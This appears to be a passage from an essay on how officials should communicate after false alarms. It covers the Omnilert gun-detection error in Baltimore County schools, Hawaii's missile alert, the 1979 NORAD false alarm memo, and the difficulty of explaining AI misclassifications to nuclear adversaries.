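Baltimore County's schools have used Omnilert since 2023 and pay $2.6 million for three years. The software searches images from about 7,000 cameras. Omnilert's own staff looked at the picture of Allen, thought it showed a gun, and forwarded it within seconds, a company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner. School security staff then did better than both the software and the company's reviewers, but their decision didn't reach everyone who had seen the alert. The Baltimore Banner published the school system's timeline:

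| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | School security staff review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | Police arrive, having heard that a suspicious person has a weapon |

The principal had received the original alert but did not know it had been cancelled. Eleven minutes after the cancellation, she passed on a warning that the security office had already rejected. As in Hawaii, the alarm reached more people than the correction did, and reached them sooner. If the software had sent the cancellation to everyone who received the alert and required them to acknowledge it, the principal would probably not have called anyone.

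The company and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Each statement is defensible by itself, but together they leave nobody to explain why armed officers surrounded a boy with a snack. The wide definition of malfunction matters because it counts the whole system's false warning as a malfunction, regardless of which parts worked.

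The school system also changed its account. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by telling the school's police officer, then said on the Thursday that administrators were expected to deal directly with the central security office. The remedy was annual retraining and a reminder to the police of their after-hours procedures. Retraining may help, but it relies on a principal remembering to check at night whether an alarming message is still valid. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school security reported no false positives.

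Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. Its spokesperson said that most people would still think the image showed a gun, but the company refused to release the image, citing its privacy policy. Allen, who had seen it, said it looked like a bag of chips. With Allen's consent, the company could have released the image with his face blurred so that the public could judge.

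Allen's grandfather asked whether racial bias had played a part, since Allen is Black. School officials replied that the software flags objects, not people. That doesn't rule out bias, because a model may classify the same object differently depending on who holds it. Only comparing false alerts across pupils of different races could show whether this model does.

*AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun* (Gwilliam, 2025) reports that the software raised another false alarm on 7 November, at a second school in the county, and that police searched the building.

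### What to say, and how soon

The correction is the most urgent message after a false alarm, and it does not need to include a cause. Officials in Hawaii could have said "no missile" long before they understood why the alert had gone out. Officials should prepare the correction in advance and send it the same way as the alarm, since someone sheltering with only a phone alert to go on won't see a tweet. If a true alarm might follow, they should also say that the system is still working.

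Officials can wait to explain the cause, because early explanations are often wrong. On the day of the Hawaii alert, Governor David Ige said that an employee had pushed the wrong button. On 30 January, the FCC's investigators reported that the employee had meant to send a real alert. The difference matters because a better on-screen menu might prevent a slip, but it won't stop someone who believes a missile is coming. An official who says "we don't know yet, and will report on this date" risks looking unprepared, but won't have to retract a wrong explanation.

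Publishing error rates would help people decide how much to trust a system, if the operator also published how often it is used. Even if each of Baltimore County's 7,000 cameras caused only one false alert every ten years, there would be 700 false alerts a year, or about two a day. After the Kenwood incident, officials showed a county councilman examples of the software capturing useful information, but examples can't show how often it is wrong. A useful annual report would give the number of alerts, how many the company and the schools each cancelled, how many led to a call to the police, and how many of those involved a weapon. It should also give the number of alerts nobody could classify, since ShotSpotter's accuracy figures depend heavily on how one counts those.

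Some operators fear that honest figures would make people ignore alarms. The tornado studies give this fear little support, since people's beliefs about false alarms did not predict what they did. But those studies measured beliefs people had formed on their own, without having just read an official figure of 75 percent.

An apology means more from someone who had the power to prevent the failure. Hawaii's agency dismissed the officer who sent the alert, and its administrator, Vern Miyagi, resigned. Miyagi had started the missile-preparedness campaign and answered for the missing safeguards, so the public could see that responsibility extended beyond the officer. An apology from the officer alone would have suggested that the dismissal had fixed the problem.

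New rules after Hawaii's false missile alert did not cover everyone who can cause a false alert. In July 2018 the FCC adopted a requirement that broadcasters and cable companies report any false alert they discover they have carried, but it does not apply to the state agency that writes the alert. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that FEMA had only limited responsibility for sending and cancelling state and local alerts, although they pass through its system.

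### Secrecy and the 1979 memo

Harold Brown's memo to President Carter about the false alarm of November 1979 shows how differently a government can describe the same failure in private and in public. Brown wrote that the alarm had raised questions at home and abroad among people "unfamiliar with the technical and procedural safeguards". If Congress, the media or allies asked more, he wrote, officials should stress that the nuclear forces had never been activated, that staff had identified the malfunction very quickly, and that the way the system had worked afterwards was reassuring.

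All of that was defensible, but Brown also told Carter that the incident "causes me real concern", that people had made mistakes, and that NORAD's computers still had bugs. The points for the public included none of this. Brown assured the president that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD's inquiry still had months to run and never established the cause. False alarms returned in June 1980 because of a different fault, and the worried outsiders then looked better informed than Brown had suggested.

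There was a real case for keeping the memo secret. It described how direct sensor data had exposed the false attack, which an enemy who wanted to fake or hide an attack would have liked to know. A government may also reasonably fear that news of a false alarm during a crisis will frighten the public or encourage an opponent to doubt its deterrent.

These reasons weaken with time, but the secrecy long outlasted them. Hart and Goldwater published much of the same information within a year, but the memo stayed classified until November 2013, 34 years after Brown wrote it. In 2012 Pentagon reviewers were still blacking out whole pages of Brown's later memo on the 1980 alarms, as the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, complained. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary and CIA director, had described the famous telephone call in a memoir long before then.

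Secrecy also left room for errors in the public account. The doubtful story of the wrong tape made the 1979 failure look like one person's carelessness. An early public statement that the cause was unknown, and that NORAD had failed to get money for a separate test computer, would have shown Congress what to fund without revealing anything useful to an enemy about the sensors.

A sensible rule would time the release of each fact by how long publishing it would be dangerous. Within days, the government could publish the time of the alarm, which forces moved and the state of the inquiry. It could withhold sensor details until a fixed review date. The Pentagon's silence about the Chinese ship would not meet this standard, because the Pentagon could confirm that an AI-written report was wrong without revealing which signals anyone had intercepted.

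### Explaining a malfunction to an adversary

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter about the 1979 alarm, worried that American equipment had falsely signalled a nuclear attack. According to Unredacted, Pentagon officials treated the letter as a propaganda ploy and drafted a harsh reply that called its claims "inaccurate and unacceptable". A State Department official had advised a serious conversation about safeguards. That would have been wiser, even if the letter was partly propaganda, because the Soviet Union had an obvious interest in whether American computers could start a war.

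The two countries already had ways to talk. They had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. That wording fits a strange radar detection better than a false warning produced by a country's own computer, as happened at NORAD in 1979, because then there is no object or interference to report. It could fit an AI model's error poorly for the same reason.

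A prompt message that an alert was a malfunction may persuade nobody, because an attacker would say the same thing. Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an American alert is preparation for a real attack. If Washington calls to say it was a malfunction, the call by itself leaves the chance at 5 percent. Suppose Russian satellites then show the bombers shutting down their engines, which an honest government would always order but an attacker would order only one time in ten. The chance falls to (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.5 percent. A hotline message is therefore most useful when it tells the other side what to look for.

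Advance notice works better than a later explanation because it arrives before anyone is afraid. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. But the notice has to reach the people watching the sensors. Norway told Russia about its research rocket weeks before the 1995 launch, but the message never reached the radar crew. Similar confusion can arise within one country. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake-warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted over a million people, as Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner describe in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*.

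Silence and hasty explanations are also dangerous. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between their militaries and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not grant. In August India dismissed three officers, saying they had departed from procedure. Pakistan had shown restraint despite having good reason to doubt the first account.

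AI makes such explanations harder to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the weapons covered by older arms control, which relied on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. No comparable instrument can show why a neural network reported an attack, and experts do not yet generally accept the evidence produced by methods for reading a network's internal workings.

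A government almost certainly won't give an adversary the model and sensor data that would let it reproduce the error, because the adversary would also learn how to cause the error on purpose. The government also can't easily promise that a retrained model won't fail in a new way. The adversary may suspect that "the AI did it" is an excuse for testing its reactions.

This makes physical evidence more important, but explanation can still help. Even if a government doesn't know why its model failed, it can tell the other side that it has switched the model off and that officers are relying on separate radar and satellite readings. It can also say which aircraft are returning to base, which the other side can check for itself. It would help if both sides agreed in peacetime to send such a message after any false alarm that moves nuclear forces, whether or not they know the cause.

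Fujimoto and Benz favour confidence-building measures of this sort, which promote openness rather than limit weapons, partly because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. The need for such measures has grown since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The separate 1971 and 1988 agreements did not expire with it, but neither requires a country to tell its rival that a computer has falsely reported an attack.
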